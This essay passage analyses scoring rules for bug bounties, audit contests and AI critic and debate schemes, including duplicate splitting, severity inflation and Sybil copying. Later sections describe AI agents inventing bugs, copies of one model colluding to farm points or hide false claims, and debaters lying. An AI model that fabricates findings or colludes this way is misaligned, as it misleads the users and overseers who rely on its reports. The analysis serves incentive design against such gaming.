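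A false claim has no real severity, so a proportional penalty has to depend on the severity the finder claimed. This gives her a reason to label a doubtful claim as low. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being right and would be high severity if it were. Under the 20% rule, labelling it high earns 1.6 points on average. Labelling it low reduces the possible penalty from 2 points to 0.2, and if the judge raises the severity of true findings without penalty, the average score rises to 2.86. The organiser can prevent this by never awarding more points than the claimed severity allows, which cuts the average score for the low label to 0.16. But this also penalises newcomers who underrate their findings.

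### Severity inflation

Without a penalty tied to the label, finders have an incentive to overstate severity. Suppose a finder has a true medium-severity flaw, worth 3 points, and there is a 20% chance that the judge will accept it as high-severity, worth 10. If the judge otherwise corrects the label and awards the 3 points, calling the flaw high-severity earns 4.4 points on average. CodeHawks lets its judges correct labels and does not directly penalize wrong ones, although it warns that finders who repeatedly mislabel flaws may lose credibility.

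Having a judge set the severity therefore limits inflation but doesn't remove the motive for it. A client who pays for each bug saves money by downgrading it, so it also matters who sets the final grade. On test IO, a platform where people test software for bugs, a team leader sets the severity. According to test IO's *When do you receive bonuses?*, the tester's pay is based on the team leader's grade even if the customer changes the severity. In a fixed-pool contest, the client pays the same total whatever the grades are.

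Another remedy is to charge for exaggeration. Let the finder lose a fraction d of the difference between the points she claimed and the points the judge awards. If the judge accepts an inflated label with probability x, exaggerating stops paying when

d > x/(1 − x).

For x = 20%, d must exceed a quarter, so a finder who calls a medium a high must lose more than 1.75 points whenever the judge notices. Code4rena can be much harsher and pay nothing for a clearly inflated report. That makes this exaggeration unprofitable unless its chance of success is over 30%, but a finder who honestly misjudged the severity could also be paid nothing. Such penalties also need the rule that nobody earns more than their claimed severity is worth, or finders will label everything low.

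Code4rena also discourages reports that understate a flaw. When several contestants report the same vulnerability, the judge may give only 25%, 50% or 75% credit to those who miss its worst consequence or fail to justify it. A contestant who noticed only that the accounts don't balance after a double withdrawal might earn 2.5, 5 or 7.5 points instead of 10, before points are shared among contestants. This rewards people for working out what an attacker could do, which is often the hardest part. But it also gives them a reason to describe the worst consequence they can imagine, so it works best alongside a penalty for exaggeration.

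Large numbers of minor reports can distort a contest even if everyone labels them honestly. Suppose a single pool pays for five highs, ten mediums and a hundred lows, with no duplicates, and the weights are 10, 3 and 1. The lows would earn 100 of the 180 points, or 56% of the money. Paying for lows from a separate, fixed pool prevents this. In an example in Code4rena's *Historical info*, $5,000 of a $50,000 prize fund went to low-severity reports, while $42,500 went to highs and mediums.

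Under Code4rena's later rules, each contestant put all their low-severity findings into one report, and only the three best reports earned money. Cantina also judges minor findings by quality and ignores their number. These rules stop people from padding their submissions, but they widen the gap between a low and a medium, which makes it more tempting to exaggerate a low finding. GitHub's bounty similarly jumps from $250 for a low to $2,000 for a medium, so a 20% chance of an undeserved upgrade is worth $350, more than the low bounty.

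### Critiques scored for helpfulness

An early attempt to train AI critics left severity out of the score. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Human labellers marked critiques as helpful or not, and the models learned to predict these labels. A critique's helpfulness score was the predicted probability that a labeller would mark it helpful.

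This score could favour nitpicks. A model might be 95% sure that a remark about a missing detail is valid, but only 60% sure that a summary has reversed the story's ending. If the model picks the critique with the highest expected score, it will choose the missing detail. With severity weights of 1 and 10 and a flat penalty of 2 for an invalid critique, the expected scores would be 0.85 and 5.2, and the model would choose the more serious objection.

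The experiments give only weak evidence that this happened. When labellers could see up to eight AI critiques, sorted by helpfulness, they submitted about 50% more critiques and took most of them from the AI's suggestions. Critiques they rated as minor increased most, though major and critical ones also became more common. But the labellers saw all the critiques, so the score affected only the order, and minor flaws may be more numerous. The critiques also helped labellers find flaws deliberately hidden in a summary, which they did 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Saunders and colleagues checked for nitpicking by asking labellers whether critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful. Their model did better than the other models they tried, but substantially worse than people.

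Scoring should account for severity even when the critic is told to ignore minor flaws, because the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had that instruction and still learned to nitpick.

### Paying for errors in science

Researchers at the University of Bern are trying severity-based pay in a programme called ERROR, which pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential scientific papers, mostly in psychology. Each reviewer gets a base payment plus an amount that depends on how severe ERROR's staff judge the mistakes to be. The University of Bern's *ERROR* gives the programme's budget as 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028.

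Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (2024) lists the payments in dollars.

| Outcome of the review | Payment to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| No errors | At least $285 |
| Significant errors | More than $1,000 |
| Recommendation to retract the paper | A further $2,835 |

A review that leads to a recommended retraction therefore pays more than thirteen times the minimum. The paper's authors also get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none, according to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. So if ERROR considers an error serious, the reviewer earns more and the authors earn less. The authors can respond before ERROR makes its recommendation.

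The base payment addresses one problem with steep severity weights, because a reviewer who finds only small mistakes still gets paid for looking. In the first completed review, described in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found a coding mistake in a figure, overlooked studies and wrongly copied values, none of which affected the paper's results. The author, Jan Wessel, then had his trainees recheck the studies in his literature review. They found more mistakes but also introduced new ones.

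In January 2025, ERROR (2025) reported its first major error, in a 2018 paper on regional racial bias and the use of lethal force by police. The error affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. In the July 2025 letter *The ERROR project*, programme head Malte Elson counted four completed reviews, including that one. ERROR had planned about a hundred over four years.

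Four papers are far too few to estimate how common serious errors are, and they aren't a random sample. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, and by August 2024 it had selected 134 papers but obtained agreement for only 17. Authors who doubt their own results have a reason to refuse. ERROR also offers the severity bonus to reviewers generally, so its results can't show whether reviewers would have searched less carefully for a fixed fee.

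## How should credit be shared when several participants find the same flaw?

Severity weights set how many points a flaw is worth, but not how to share them when several finders report it. If n finders report a flaw of weight w, the organiser could give each of them w points, give w points only to the first, or split w equally among them. The organiser could also shrink the total as n grows and split what is left, or award points only for flaws that a single finder reported. The table shows what each finder gets for a flaw worth ten points.

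| Rule | Points for each finder | 1 finder | 2 finders | 3 finders | 10 finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | w | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First only | w for the first, 0 for the rest | 10 | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |
| Equal split | w/n | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Split with decay, d = 0.85 | w × dⁿ⁻¹/n | 10 | 4.25 | 2.41 | 0.23 |
| Unique only | w if n = 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

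When d is 1, the decay formula is the same as the equal split, and as d approaches 0, it approaches the rule that credits only unique findings.

### Average and marginal contributions

The Shapley value from game theory supports the equal split. It gives each participant the value they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The first finder to arrive adds w, and later finders add nothing because the client already knows about the flaw. Each of the n finders arrives before the others in 1/n of the orders, so each gets w/n. With several flaws, a participant's credit is the sum of their shares.

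The unique-only rule credits each participant with their marginal contribution, which is what the client would have lost if only that participant had been absent. If two participants find the same flaw, neither gets credit for it, because the other would still have found it. This holds even though the client would have missed the flaw if both had been absent.

The choice of rule can change where finders search. Suppose a finder has time to examine one of two modules. The first contains a flaw that she has an 80% chance of finding, but two other people will find it anyway. The second contains a flaw that she has only a 20% chance of finding, and nobody else will look there. Both flaws are worth ten points, but only searching the second module helps the client. Full credit gives her an average of 8 points for the first module and 2 for the second. An equal split gives her 2.67 and 2, so she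 picks the first module under both rules. With a decay of 0.9, the first module is worth 2.16 points, and she still picks it. With a decay of 0.85, it is worth 1.93, so she switches to the second. She also picks the second under the unique-only rule, which gives her nothing for the first.

However, a finder usually can't tell how many others will report a flaw, so under the unique-only rule she may decide that an obvious one isn't worth writing up. Suppose five people notice the same ten-point flaw, and each considers the effort of writing a report equivalent to losing one point. If they all reason the same way, each will report it with a probability of about 44%, because at that rate the expected score from reporting is one point, just enough to offset the effort. About 6% of the time, nobody will report the flaw, even though all five have seen it. Under an equal split, all five would report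 it, because each would earn 2 points even if everyone else reported it too.

If finders are equally fast, paying only the first gives each of them the same average reward as an equal split. It also gives them a reason to hurry, which helps when attackers could already be using the flaw. At Code4rena, it didn't usually matter who reported first, but for "live criticals" only reports that met special conditions for prompt reporting were eligible for payment. Order doesn't matter at Cantina either, which encourages finders to spend time on their reports. A race would reward hasty reports, and somebody who spent a week on a flaw could earn nothing because a rival submitted an hour earlier.

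### Code4rena's formula and its bonuses

Code4rena used the decay rule with d = 0.85. Three contestants who reported the same high-severity flaw therefore split 10 × 0.85², or 7.225 points, for a base of 2.41 each. The contestant whose report the judge selected for the published audit got 30% more, or 3.13. The points were shares in a fixed prize pool. In the platform's example, the contestant with the selected report earned 1,040 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the other two earned 800 each.

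The effect is much stronger in a larger group. In another of its examples, contestants found two flaws, both high severity, and shared 5,000 USDC. One flaw had a single finder, who earned 4,798.84. The other had 19 reports, of which the best earned 22.16. Three more reports with full credit earned 17.05 each, and reports that missed part of the impact earned between 4.26 and 12.79. All 19 together earned about 4% of the money.

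If the finders of each flaw had split its credit equally, with no bonus and full marks for every report, the sole finder would have earned 2,500 USDC and each of the others about 132. If duplicates hadn't reduced the credit for a report, each of the twenty reports would have earned 250. Because the pool is fixed, the decay moves money from commonly found flaws to rare ones without saving the client any. If the contest had turned up only one flaw, its finders would have shared the whole pool at any rate of decay.

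Code4rena also changed how it handled duplicates that earned only partial credit. Until April 2024, according to Code4rena's notes on its past formulas, marking down two of three reports didn't change the points of the third. The later rules kept the group's total the same by giving the points that marked-down reports lost to the rest of the group. If the judge gave two of three reports 25% credit, the best report's points rose from 3.13 to 5.74. This gave contestants a reason to want other reports in their group marked down.

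Two bonuses, each worth 10% of the pool for high and medium flaws, followed different rules. The Hunter bonus went to the contestant with the most points under an equal split, counting only full-credit findings from groups of fewer than five. The Gatherer bonus did not reduce credit for duplicates, so it partly compensated thorough contestants whose findings were mostly duplicates. Its score was ten times the share of all high-severity flaws the contestant found, plus three times the share of all mediums. A contestant who found three of four highs and five of ten mediums would score 7.5 + 1.5, or 9. The platform thus used decay, an equal split and full credit in the same contest.

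Code4rena announced its closure on 13 May 2026 and planned to finish its current contests and bounties first, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026). Other platforms still use similar rules. For example, Cantina gives two finders of a high-severity flaw 4.5 points each and three finders 2.7 each, which matches multiplying the total by 0.9 for each additional finder.

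At AgentArena, Nethermind takes one point off a flaw's weight for each duplicate, down to a minimum, and splits the rest equally among the AI agents that found it. Six agents that find the same high-severity flaw share 11 of the original 16 points, or 69%. Code4rena's formula would leave them 44%.

### Submitting the same flaw under several names

The decay is partly meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as several. Under an equal split, a contestant who finds the same flaw as one rival can open a second account, report the flaw again and raise her share from half to two-thirds. With decay, the extra report also shrinks the total credit for the flaw.

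*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025), a post for the security firm yAudit, shows that decay often fails to deter participants from submitting copies of their own findings from other accounts. If three people find a high-severity flaw and the decay is 0.9, each gets 2.7 points. If one of them adds two copies, there are five reports worth 1.31 points each. She collects 3.94 points for her three reports, and her two honest rivals drop to 1.31 each. A sole finder only lowers her own score by copying, because she has no rivals to take points from.

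The next table extends the calculation to other rules, again for a flaw worth ten points.

| Rule | Sole finder adds one copy | One of three finders adds two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 10 → 20 | 10 → 30 |
| Equal split | 10 → 10 | 3.33 → 6.00 |
| AgentArena, rescaled to ten points | 10 → 9.4 | 2.92 → 4.50 |
| Decay of 0.9 | 10 → 9.0 | 2.70 → 3.94 |
| Decay of 0.85 | 10 → 8.5 | 2.41 → 3.13 |
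| Unique only | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

At 0.9, anyone who finds the same flaw as at least one rival can raise their score by submitting one to five extra copies. At 0.85, only one or two extra copies are sure to raise their score, and the largest possible gain on a high-severity flaw falls from 1.24 points to 0.72.

A steeper decay could remove the incentive entirely. If m other people have found the flaw, one extra copy pays when

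d > (m + 2)/[2(m + 1)].

With one rival, copying raises a contestant's score only if d is above 0.75, but with many rivals d need only be above 0.5. The organiser would therefore have to set d at 0.5 or lower to ensure that copying never helps. Two honest finders of a ten-point flaw would then get at most 2.5 points each, and three would get at most 0.83 each. Preventing Sybil attacks through the formula alone would thus greatly reduce honest contestants' scores when they find the same flaw.

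The copier's main difficulty is that she doesn't know whether she has any rivals. Suppose she thinks at most one other person has found the flaw. With a decay of 0.9, adding a copy gains her 0.9 points if that rival exists and loses her 1 point if not, so she needs to be more than about 53% sure that the rival exists to expect a gain. With a decay of 0.85, she needs to be more than about 73% sure.

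Live judging, in which judges process reports while the contest is still running, can remove this uncertainty. A contestant can submit each flaw once, wait for the judge to mark some of them as duplicates, and copy only those. Drastic Watermelon notes that some platforms have responded by delaying judgments or disclosing less. If contestants learn about duplicates only after submissions close, they have to guess which flaws to copy. But honest contestants then lose early feedback that could have saved them from writing up flaws others had already reported.

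Immunefi has introduced a tool that can flag duplicates before a researcher submits a report, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). The tool should save a good deal of work, but in a contest with decay it would also show a copier which flaws to copy.

Drastic Watermelon analyses what the formulas allow, doesn't report any cheating, and concludes that audit contests still work mainly because large-scale copying is hard. A copier needs several accounts, perhaps with identity and tax documents, and has to vary the timing and style of her reports. AI systems can rewrite a report in a dozen styles, so writing style is probably no longer much protection. Identity checks look more useful, and Ng reports that HackerOne began requiring them in the third quarter of 2026.

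### Do more searchers find more?

So far the number of people searching has been fixed, but the sharing rule also affects who takes part. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) uses much the same model as the later work on planted bugs, but with a single object to find. People weigh their own search costs against the expected prize. One finder, chosen at random, gets the whole prize, so each finder receives the same amount on average as under an equal split.

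Inviting more people adds potential searchers, but each expects a smaller share of the prize and is less likely to search. Either effect can be stronger. In one example, the prize is 1, anyone who searches succeeds, and most people's search costs are close to 1.

| People invited | Highest cost at which a person searches | Chance that somebody finds the object |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.915 | 31.1% |
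| 3 | 0.895 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 0.883 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 0.874 | 29.5% |
| 6 | 0.867 | 29.9% |

Each person's probability of searching falls from about 17% when two people are invited to about 8% when four are, because many people have costs in the narrow range between 0.883 and 0.915. The chance of success falls only slightly here, and it starts rising again from the fifth person. Gersbach and colleagues also prove that inviting more people always helps if the object is hard enough to find. So crowding is mostly a problem for easy flaws and large prizes.

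Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find an object if searching costs everyone something. In another example, the prize is 1, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the object, and costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. Ten people find it 48% of the time and a hundred find it 74% of the time, but no crowd finds it more than about 80% of the time.

Gersbach and colleagues then divide a fixed budget into several prizes, each for a different finder. They prove that putting the whole budget into a single prize gives the best chance of discovery. With several prizes, some of the money stays unspent when only one person succeeds, so searching is less attractive. This result doesn't count against the equal split, which pays out the same total however many finders there are.

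But the organiser may care about more than discovery. In their example, two people have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, anyone who searches succeeds, the budget is 1, and the organiser values the discovery at 2. The table gives their results for one and two prizes, and the results of applying the other rules to the same case.

| Rule | Chance that each person searches | Chance of discovery | Average payout | Organiser's average gain |
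|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit, 1 for each finder | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Single prize or equal split | 67% | 89% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Decay of 0.85 | 63% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 | 60% | 84% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Unique only | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The unique-only rule is best for the organiser because it avoids paying twice for the same discovery, although it misses the flaw a quarter of the time. If the discovery were worth 5 instead of 2, the equal split would be better, at 3.56 against 3.25. Rules that punish duplicates therefore suit flaws of moderate value, and a client who could lose everything to one missed bug should prefer a rule that attracts more searchers. Gersbach and colleagues add that an organiser who can choose the prize size can do just as well with one smaller prize. In a fixed-pool contest, the decay affects participation less because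 the money goes to other flaws.

In real contests, extra participants seem to mostly submit duplicate findings. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* examined about three years of Code4rena's reports and identified the smallest group of contestants in each contest who together found every reported flaw. The average number of contestants almost doubled over the period, but the size of this group stayed about the same.

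Nobody knows beforehand who will be in the small group, so the client couldn't have just hired them and skipped the contest. A larger crowd may also make the right people more likely to turn up. Consensys Diligence found that removing the most skilled contestants did the most damage, but that the rest still added value.

### What duplicates are worth

The rules that reward uniqueness treat a second report as worthless, but it can be good evidence that the first is true. Suppose an unchecked claim has a 40% chance of being true, and a second finder would make the same claim 30% of the time if the flaw is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. A matching report then raises the probability to about 91%. If the finders use the same AI model and share its mistakes, the second might repeat a false claim 20% of the time, and a matching report would raise the probability only to 50%. Even many matching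 reports can be wrong, as when Agarwal's ten reviewers all endorsed the same false claim about OpenSSL.

Duplicates also suggest that an attacker could find the flaw. In Bitcoin We Trust's *The End of Long Embargoes* (2026) reports that this concern led the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, to stop keeping flaws secret for long periods if an AI model could easily rediscover them. A client should probably hurry to fix a flaw that 19 contestants found in a week, even though the decay formula pays almost nothing for it.

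The overlap between finders can also help estimate how many flaws are still hidden. Suppose one finder reports 12 real flaws, another reports 10, and 6 are the same. The first finder caught 6 of the second's 10 flaws, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all flaws. If her 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 20. The two have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. In general,

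estimated total = (first finder's flaws × second finder's flaws) / shared flaws.

This works like the estimate from seeded flaws, but uses the flaws one finder reported in place of the planted ones. It assumes that the finders work independently and examine the same code, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the judge correctly decides which findings are real and which are shared.

The last assumption is nearly always false, and the estimate tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws that each finder catches 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finder catches 15% of the time. Each finder reports about 12 flaws, and they share between 8 and 9, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 17, which leaves only one or two flaws to find, but 14 or 15 actually remain. Two AI systems based on the same model may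 well produce the same underestimate. If the finders specialise in different parts of the code, they share too few flaws and the estimate is too high.

Small numbers make the estimate even less reliable. If the judge decides that one of the six shared flaws is two different ones, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24, and the estimated number still unfound rises from 4 to 7.

Rules that reward unique findings distort this estimate, because finders leave out flaws they expect others to report. If the second finder in the example doesn't submit three of the shared flaws, the client sees 12 and 7 findings with 3 in common. The estimated total becomes 28, with 12 still to find, though the code hasn't changed.

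Charging for duplicates strengthens this incentive to stay quiet. Ng reports that in October 2026 the bounty program for Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, began requiring researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate. Suppose such a fee is 5% of the reward, duplicates earn nothing, and half of all real findings are duplicates. A finder then needs to be 10% sure of her claim before submitting it, instead of the 5% she would need if there were no duplicates.

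A client learns much more from the second report of a flaw than from the nineteenth. An organiser who wants early duplicates could pay a small fixed amount for the first one or two and nothing for later ones. The organiser would need to check identities, because participants could otherwise easily collect the extra payment by resubmitting their own findings under another name.

Code4rena once tried to remove the most predictable duplicates before people started work. It began each audit with a one-hour race between automated tools and shared the best tool's report with all contestants within a day. Code4rena explained that contestants could no longer earn money for anything the best tools had found, so it didn't have to reward a hundred people for the same easy flaw. It later dropped the race, but an organiser could still run a current AI model first and share its findings with participants.

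### Deciding what counts as the same flaw

Every rule except full credit depends on how the judge groups reports, and even full credit needs a way to stop one finder from reporting the same flaw twice. Grouping can be hard. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, one function in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, had five places where it could read or write past the end of a block of memory. Zhang and colleagues describe these as distinct flaws that differed only by line number. The competing systems that grouped crashes by function or by general similarity couldn't tell them apart.

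Some of the same contest's systems recognised the five flaws as one repeated pattern and fixed them together. Three teams repaired flaws in this project that they had no proof of. So the five could reasonably count as one mistake or as five, and DARPA counted them as five. Code4rena's test is whether a reasonable fix to the root cause would stop every exploit. The result here is arguable, because the root cause could be either the programmer's repeated habit or each separate line.

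The decision can be worth a lot of points. Suppose Ana reports all five overflows, Ben reports only one, and each flaw is worth ten points with a decay of 0.85. If the judge treats the overflows as a single flaw, Ana and Ben get 4.25 points each. If the judge counts five flaws, Ana gets 44.25 and Ben still gets 4.25. Finders therefore have a reason to split one mistake into as many reports as possible, and their rivals have a reason to call those reports duplicates.

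The opposite mistake is to count one flaw many times. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and broke down. To spot such repeats, the finalists compared the inputs, the error messages and the sequence of function calls that led to each crash. Theori and Fuzzing Brain also asked language models to group proofs that meant the same thing. But Zhang and colleagues found that timeouts are hard to separate because they look so alike. In pdfbox, a library for reading PDF files, four flaws made the program run until it timed out.

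Testing each fix against the other exploits, as 42-b3yond-6ug's system did, is a more direct way to identify duplicates, but the result depends on the fix. If a fix blocks all files above a certain size, it may stop several unrelated exploits, and if it covers only one route to the mistake, an exploit that uses another route will look like a separate flaw. The organiser can reduce disputes by stating in advance how broad a fix may be and whether a mistake repeated in several places counts once or several times.

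As more reports arrive, platforms are automating some of this work. Ng reports that HackerOne now uses AI agents to close clear-cut duplicates. A tool may merge reports that merely resemble each other, and the finder of a unique flaw then loses more points if the decay is steep. If a judge wrongly groups a unique ten-point finding with four others, its finder gets 2 points under an equal split but only 1.04 with a decay of 0.85. An organiser who doubts the grouping should therefore choose a gentler decay and rely more on identity checks to prevent copying.

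## How should those who dispute or judge findings be scored?

Contestants who share a fixed prize pool gain when a rival's finding is rejected, even if the finding is true. An organiser who wants honest disputes therefore has to pay challengers according to whether they were right. Judges need a similar incentive, since they can save a lot of effort by ruling without examining the finding.

### Three agents with three scores

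A simple scheme for all three roles spread among programmers in 2026. *How To Be A World-Class Agentic Engineer* (@systematicls, 2026) proposes using three agents with different goals to get more reliable bug reports from AI coding agents. These agents try hard to give users what they ask for, so an agent told to find a bug will make one up if it can't find one.

The finder earns 1 point for a minor bug, 5 for one with some impact and 10 for a critical one. The challenger earns a bug's points for disproving it but loses twice as many for disputing a real one. A third agent judges between them. In *Agentic Debate*, an adaptation that covers plans and decisions as well as code, the judge gains 1 point for a correct ruling and loses 1 for a wrong one. The judge is told that the user already knows the right answers.

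Within two days of the article's publication on 3 March, danpeg (2026) had turned the scheme into *bug-hunt*, an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code. Its agents work in isolation and, as in Agarwal's method, pass on their findings without their reasoning.

These agents' scores are only text in their prompts, and according to *Adversarial Bug Hunt*, another adaptation, nobody keeps count of them. Whether such prompts change an agent's behaviour is a separate question from whether the rules would suit participants who actually earned the points.

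### What each role should do

This analysis assumes that a later check shows which claims were true. The finder loses nothing when a claim fails, so it maximizes its score by reporting anything with the slightest chance of being a bug. This is deliberate, because @systematicls wants a list of every possible bug for the other two agents to cut down. But if the finder also sets the severity, it scores highest by calling every bug critical. A real but minor bug then earns 10 points instead of 1, and the challenger has no incentive to correct the label because it earns points only for showing that a bug isn't real. Awarding the challenger the nine-point difference for successfully disputing the severity would fix this.

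Let q be the probability, in the challenger's view, that a claim worth w points is false. Disputing the claim earns

qw − 2(1 − q)w = (3q − 2)w

on average, so the challenger should dispute when q is above two-thirds. The weight cancels out, and the challenger needs the same confidence for a minor bug as for a critical one. More generally, if a wrongful dispute costs k times the weight, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

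Doubling the loss for disputing a real finding protects careful finders better than careless ones. Of Ben's forty claims in the earlier example, 31 were false. If each claim is worth ten points, a challenger who disputes all of them without reading any gains 310 points and loses 180. Ana had six real findings and two false claims, so a challenger who disputes all of hers gains 20 points and loses 120. Blanket disputes against Ben become unprofitable only if k is above 31/9, or about 3.4. Below that, only the judge protects his nine real findings from such disputes.

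The right multiple also depends on what a mistake costs the client. If dismissing a real flaw costs L and letting a false claim through costs F, then k should be L/F. In the lending example, the double withdrawal had an expected harm of $600,000 and the rounding error $1,000. If a false claim wastes $100 of an engineer's time and nobody reviews the disputes, k should be 6,000 for the first and 10 for the second. A good judge would uphold most real flaws that were wrongly disputed, which lowers both numbers, but the multiple should still vary with severity.

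Challengers also have little reason to examine the claims of a good finder. If only 5% of critical claims are false, testing one earns the challenger half a point on average, which may not be worth the effort. An organiser could plant some false claims to keep challengers attentive, much as DARPA did with its false security alerts.

The judge's best strategy is to choose whichever side is more likely to be right. It should therefore reject some claims that nobody disputed, because a challenger stays quiet about a claim it thinks is 60% likely to be false. A judge that takes silence as agreement will accept these claims.

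Giving judges 1 point for each correct ruling and subtracting 1 for each wrong one rewards lazy judging when most claims have the same answer. A judge who rejects all of Ben's claims unread gets 31 right and nine wrong, for 22 points out of a possible 40. Giving real claims 31/9 times the weight of false ones would reduce that judge's score to zero. The ±1 score also penalizes rejecting a real claim and accepting a false one equally, so a judge who is 60% sure that a critical claim is false will reject it, even though the client would probably want to investigate a 40% chance of theft.

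Somebody also has to check the judge. @systematicls leaves this to the user, who inspects the bugs the judge accepts. If the user assumes every rejection was right, the judge scores highest by rejecting everything, so the user needs to inspect some rejected claims too.

### Why not use one investigator?

Having one agent look for evidence on both sides of each claim, without a separate challenger, can be a bad idea when pay depends only on the final decision. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why in "Advocates" (1999). Evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, so an investigator who finds both may leave the decision, and therefore her pay, the same as if she had found nothing.

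Suppose a company has scheduled a software release. It would delay the release if it had evidence of a serious flaw, and release early if it had evidence that the software is sound. If it has no evidence, or evidence on both sides, it keeps to the schedule. Searching for either kind of evidence costs an investigator 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't see whether she searches, so it pays her only if the release date changes.

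If she searches on one side, she has a 40% chance of being paid. Searching on both sides raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because the two results may cancel out. The extra eight percentage points justify the second search only if the payment is at least 12.5, which costs the company 6 on average. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, the second would lower her chance of being paid from 60% to 48%, and no payment of this kind would make it worthwhile for her.

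Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each one only when the decision goes their way. If both search, each has a 24% chance of success, so a payment of about 4.2 is enough. The average cost falls from 6 to 2. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has an incentive to hide it.

Like the reward for winning a debate, this scheme doesn't require anyone to verify the evidence. If a check can confirm each piece of evidence, the company can pay for each side's evidence separately, and a single investigator no longer loses money by finding evidence for both sides. The argument for separate challengers then depends more on how well people or AI models spot flaws in their own claims.

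### Earning points from junk

The three-role scheme has a worse problem. When the challenger refutes a false critical claim, it gains 10 points and the finder loses nothing. Two copies of one model acting to maximize their combined score could invent a hundred critical bugs, refute them all, and earn 1,000 points without reading the code. In a bounty that paid money on these terms, one person could do the same with two accounts.

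Even without colluding, a selfish finder gains from making any claim with even a small chance of being true, and a selfish challenger gains from refuting those that turn out to be false.

Deducting from the finder whatever the challenger earns removes their joint gain, but it also discourages uncertain reports. If the finder loses 10 points for a refuted claim worth 10, it has reason to submit only claims that are more likely true than not. Reducing both the finder's penalty and the challenger's reward avoids this problem. The table shows the results for a false 10-point claim, assuming challengers refute every such claim.

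| Rule | Finder | Challenger | Combined | Finder's reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0% |
| Finder pays the full weight | −10 | +10 | 0 | 50% |
| Finder pays a quarter of the weight | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 | 20% |

Under the last rule, the organiser should also reduce the challenger's loss for a wrongful dispute from 20 points to 5. Otherwise the challenger would dispute a finding only if it was at least 89% sure.

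If the judge is another copy of the same model, the three copies together still gain a point from every invented bug, because the judge earns 1 for ruling correctly. The organiser could deduct an extra point from the finder or take the judge's points from a separate pool that doesn't grow with the number of claims.

The charge still leaves the pair another way to collude. The challenger can stay quiet about the finder's false claims, and the pair gain 10 points for each one the judge accepts. To prevent this, the organiser could penalise the challenger whenever a later check exposes a false claim that it let pass. A penalty equal to the claim's weight would cancel the pair's gain. In the original scheme, it would also lower the challenger's threshold from two-thirds to one-half, because staying quiet about a false claim could now lose it points.

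This remedy needs a check that doesn't depend on the colluding agents. Using a different model as the judge helps with this, and also with the shared blind spots that worried Agarwal.

### Scoring a debate point by point

Similar problems arise in debates that award points for each argument. In Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, one of two AI systems opens with a proposal, and they then take turns. After each turn, a human judge decides whether the new argument seems to defeat the previous one. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gains nothing. The debate ends when neither side has more to say, or at random after any turn.

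In Demski's example, somebody has found $100 and asks what to do with it. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes. Each system has now gained 1 point and lost 2, so each has a score of −1.

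Because the scores accumulate, a debater caught in a lie can avoid losing more points by conceding. A reward for winning would instead encourage it to take risks to win.

Replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in a comment under the post, Demski rejected the more obvious rule of taking only 1 point from a debater whose argument is refuted. Under that rule, a debater gains 1 point for a convincing lie and loses 1 if the opponent refutes it, so the liar breaks even at worst. If there is any chance that the refutation fails or that the debate ends first, lying gains points on average.

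Suppose instead that a refuted argument costs 1 + δ points, and that the opponent refutes a given lie with probability r. A lie that initially convinces the judge then earns

1 − r(1 + δ)

on average. This is negative when r is above 1/(1 + δ). With a δ of 0.25, the rule deters lies that opponents refute more than 80% of the time. With Demski's penalty of 2 points, δ is 1 and the figure is 50%. Deterring a lie that opponents catch only one time in ten would take a δ of more than 9.

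Honest debaters face the same penalty, however, because an opponent may persuade the judge with a false reply. If this happens to true arguments with probability f, a true argument is worth making only when f is below 1/(1 + δ). The rule therefore separates truth from lies only if

f < 1/(1 + δ) < r.

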